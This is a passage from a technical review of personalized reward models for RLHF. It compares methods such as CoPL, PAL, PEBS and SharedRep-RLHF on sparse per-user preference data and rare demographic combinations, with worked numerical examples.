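*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where each person has judged only a few pairs. It builds a graph connecting each user to the responses they preferred or rejected. Each user and each response starts with a random list of numbers, and the model repeatedly updates each list from those of its neighbors in the graph. Two users who never judged the same pair can still end up with similar lists if both tend to agree with a third user. CoPL needs no further training to handle a new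 user. It averages the lists of training users who preferred some of the same responses, giving more weight to those whose predicted choices match the new user's.

In the CoPL experiments, 10,000 simulated users judged eight or 16 pairs each. With four types of user and 16 comparisons from each new user, CoPL was 61.6% accurate for the new users, against 55.7% for a pooled model and 57.1% for PAL. A separate model for each type, trained on complete data, reached 61.3%. PAL's success with the Reddit summaries therefore doesn't carry over to a harder task with sparse data. In a version with two types, the pooled model was 74.5% accurate on pairs where the types agreed and 49.9% where they disagreed.

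CoPL's data had few comparisons per person but many per type, because the types were equally common and each had at least 2,500 users. In the version with eight comparisons per person, about three users judged each pair on average, so a new user would share a pair with roughly 25 others. If the new user's tastes were rare, probably none of those 25 would share them, and their average would reflect different tastes.

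| Method | What it needs from a new person | Simulated tastes in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| *SharedRep-RLHF* | Group membership | 2 groups |
| Choi and colleagues (CoPL) | 8–16 comparisons | 2 or 4 types |
| Chen and colleagues (PAL) | 10–20 comparisons | 2 types |
| Barreto and colleagues | 10–30 comparisons | 8,192 combinations of 13 tastes |

The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the simulated tastes. Each comparison gives one yes-or-no answer, so one well-chosen pair can separate two types, but identifying one of 8,192 equally likely users takes at least 13 comparisons. Real people surely differ in more than two or four ways, so a developer should expect to need at least as many comparisons as Barreto and colleagues did.

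### Pulling personal weights toward the average

Weights from eight or ten comparisons are noisy, and none of the methods above shrinks them in proportion to their uncertainty, as the Fay–Herriot formula would. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies this kind of shrinkage to raters in PRISM. It leaves the reward model unchanged and fits a straight line for each rater that converts the model's reward into that rater's score from 0 to 100. It then shrinks each line's slope and offset toward the average.

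The typical error on held-out ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with separate lines, and 23.3 with shrunken lines. Shrinkage had a larger advantage over separate lines when data were scarce: shrunken lines beat the common line once a rater had given five ratings, while separate lines needed 20 to match it. With only three ratings, even the shrunken lines did worse than the common one.

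Despite these gains, accuracy at predicting which of two responses a rater prefers stayed at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two responses. Most of the improvement came from the offset, which cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Shrinkage also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters where unusual views matter, because shrinkage removes most of what distinguishes those with few ratings.

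*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full Bayesian reward model. It represents each user as a probability distribution over possible preferences, which narrows as the user makes more choices. The model compares this distribution with those of several shared preference styles and gives the closest styles the most weight. A penalty in training keeps users near the shared styles, much as a prior would.

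Their model also becomes less confident when the styles disagree. Suppose a user is an equal mix of two styles, one favoring response A by 3 points and the other favoring B by 1 point. The average advantage for A is 1 point, which would normally mean a 73% chance that the user prefers A. The variance between the styles is 4, so the method divides the advantage by $\sqrt{1+4\pi/8}$, or about 1.6, which lowers the prediction to 65%. Lee and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier personalized methods on three datasets, including PRISM, for both familiar and new users.

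Several other recent methods fall between one reward model for everyone and one for each person. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) sorts people into clusters. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes a shared starting point that a few training steps can adapt to each user. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model that trains briefly on a user's past choices before it scores a new response. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the model infers a new person's weights from examples in its input. All of these methods still need choices from the person or from people known to be similar.

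No experiment in this section trains a reward model on data from real people, holds out one combination of demographic attributes, and then tests the model on that combination. Such a test could compare how well average weights, a sum of main effects, and weights fitted to ten comparisons by each rater predict the held-out raters' choices.

### A taste that no shared feature captures

A reward model with shared features mispredicts a cell's preferences when its members care about something the features don't measure. Take the earlier choice between seeing a specialist in person (A) and having a phone appointment first (B). Suppose the shared features measure thoroughness and warmth, A scores 2 points higher on thoroughness, and the two are equally warm. Older rural users' other choices imply a weight of 0.5 on thoroughness. The model then predicts log-odds of 1.0, or a 73% preference for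 A, but the true figure is 38% because the specialist is a long drive away. A negative weight on thoroughness would correct this prediction, but it would also make the model favor less thorough answers to every other question.

A third feature, for how much travel a response demands, would solve the problem. If A scores 1 on it and B scores 0, a weight of −1.5 gives log-odds of $0.5 \times 2 - 1.5 = -0.5$, which corresponds to the true 38%. The model could learn this feature from other people who avoid travel, such as city residents who have trouble walking. It would then need only enough choices from older rural users to set the feature's weight. Shared features can work even when interactions are large, which an additive model can't, as long as some group that is well represented in the data cares about the same things.

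If a feature matters only in the rare cell, learning it barely lowers the training loss. Correcting the prediction from 73% to 38% lowers the average loss on the affected comparisons by about 0.27. If those comparisons are 0.1% of the data, the overall loss falls by less than 0.0003. A feature that corrects predictions from 50% to 60% on half of the data lowers the overall loss by 0.010, or 37 times as much. A model with room for only a few features will learn the broader feature first.

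Giving rare preferences more weight in the loss strengthens the model's incentive to learn them, but it can lower accuracy on common ones. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with five preference types, reweighting produced 72.7% accuracy on the rare types and 76.4% on the common ones, compared with 69.7% and 78.4% for the best adaptive model without reweighting. On their second dataset, reweighting improved accuracy for both the minority and the majority. Reweighting can't help when a combination of attributes has no examples.

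Some methods require a user's weights to be positive and sum to one, which further limits the preferences they can represent. If one prototype prefers 100-word answers and another prefers 300-word answers, the model can't represent a user who wants 50 words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL doesn't generalize to people outside the range of its prototypes. Barreto and colleagues allow negative weights, so their model can represent someone who dislikes a quality that most people like, if it has learned to measure that quality.

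### Getting a better estimate into the policy

If the policy maximizes average reward, even perfect reward estimates for every group do little for users with a rare combination of attributes, because a group with 1% of the data has only 1% of the weight in that average.

The max-min objective in *SharedRep-RLHF* avoids this averaging, but the developer then has to know which group is worst off. In that paper's analysis, the number of comparisons needed to identify it grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the gap between the two worst-off groups, so halving the gap takes about 16 times as much data. Among thousands of cells, the two worst-off will usually be very close. The algorithm also subtracts a safety margin from each group's estimated reward, but the margin depends on the total amount of data, so it is the same for a group with five comparisons as for one with 50,000, even though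 the smaller group's estimate is far less certain.

A simpler alternative is to adapt the response to each user. Barreto and colleagues had language models write up to 40 responses and used the reward model to pick the best one for each user. After 30 comparisons from a new user, the personalized choice beat the pooled reward model's choice, and its advantage grew with the number of responses. This method doesn't require retraining the policy, but it can only pick from what the policy writes. Accurate weights don't help an older rural user if all 40 responses recommend a distant specialist.

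### Demographic cells, learned types and direct questions

A developer can learn a user's preferences from the user's demographic cell, from a type inferred from past choices, or by asking. The cell is available before the user has made any choices, but it may predict little. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency explained the differences between raters' lines in PRISM. Only gender's effect on the offset survived correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. Even so, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) uses a model with components that specialize in demographic groups.

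Learned types group people by what they choose, so someone from a rare demographic cell with common tastes is no longer a rare case. The person has to make some choices before they can be matched to a type, and people with rare tastes remain hard to serve. Types also make failures harder to audit, because a developer who records no demographic attributes can't check whether the badly predicted users are mostly old, rural or both.

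Barreto and colleagues point out that people often can't fully explain why they like one response better than another, which is a good reason to learn from their choices instead of asking them questions. That is true of tone or style, but a user who has a three-hour drive to the nearest specialist can say so in one sentence. Inferring this from choices would be slow. Telling a 38% preference from a 73% one takes about 13 relevant comparisons, and if travel matters in only 2% of a user's prompts, collecting them would take about 650 prompts. Asking helps only if the reward model can use the answer, so the training data still need examples in which distance changed which response was better.

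The three sources can also be combined. A developer can start from the cell's prediction and let the user's own choices gradually replace it. Suppose the additive model predicts a 73% preference for in-person care, and the developer gives this prediction the weight of four observed choices. If the user then picks the in-person option in two of ten comparisons, the estimate becomes $(4 \times 0.73 + 2)/14$, or 35%. The right weight for the demographic prediction depends on how much people within a cell differ, and the evidence from PRISM suggests that it should be small.
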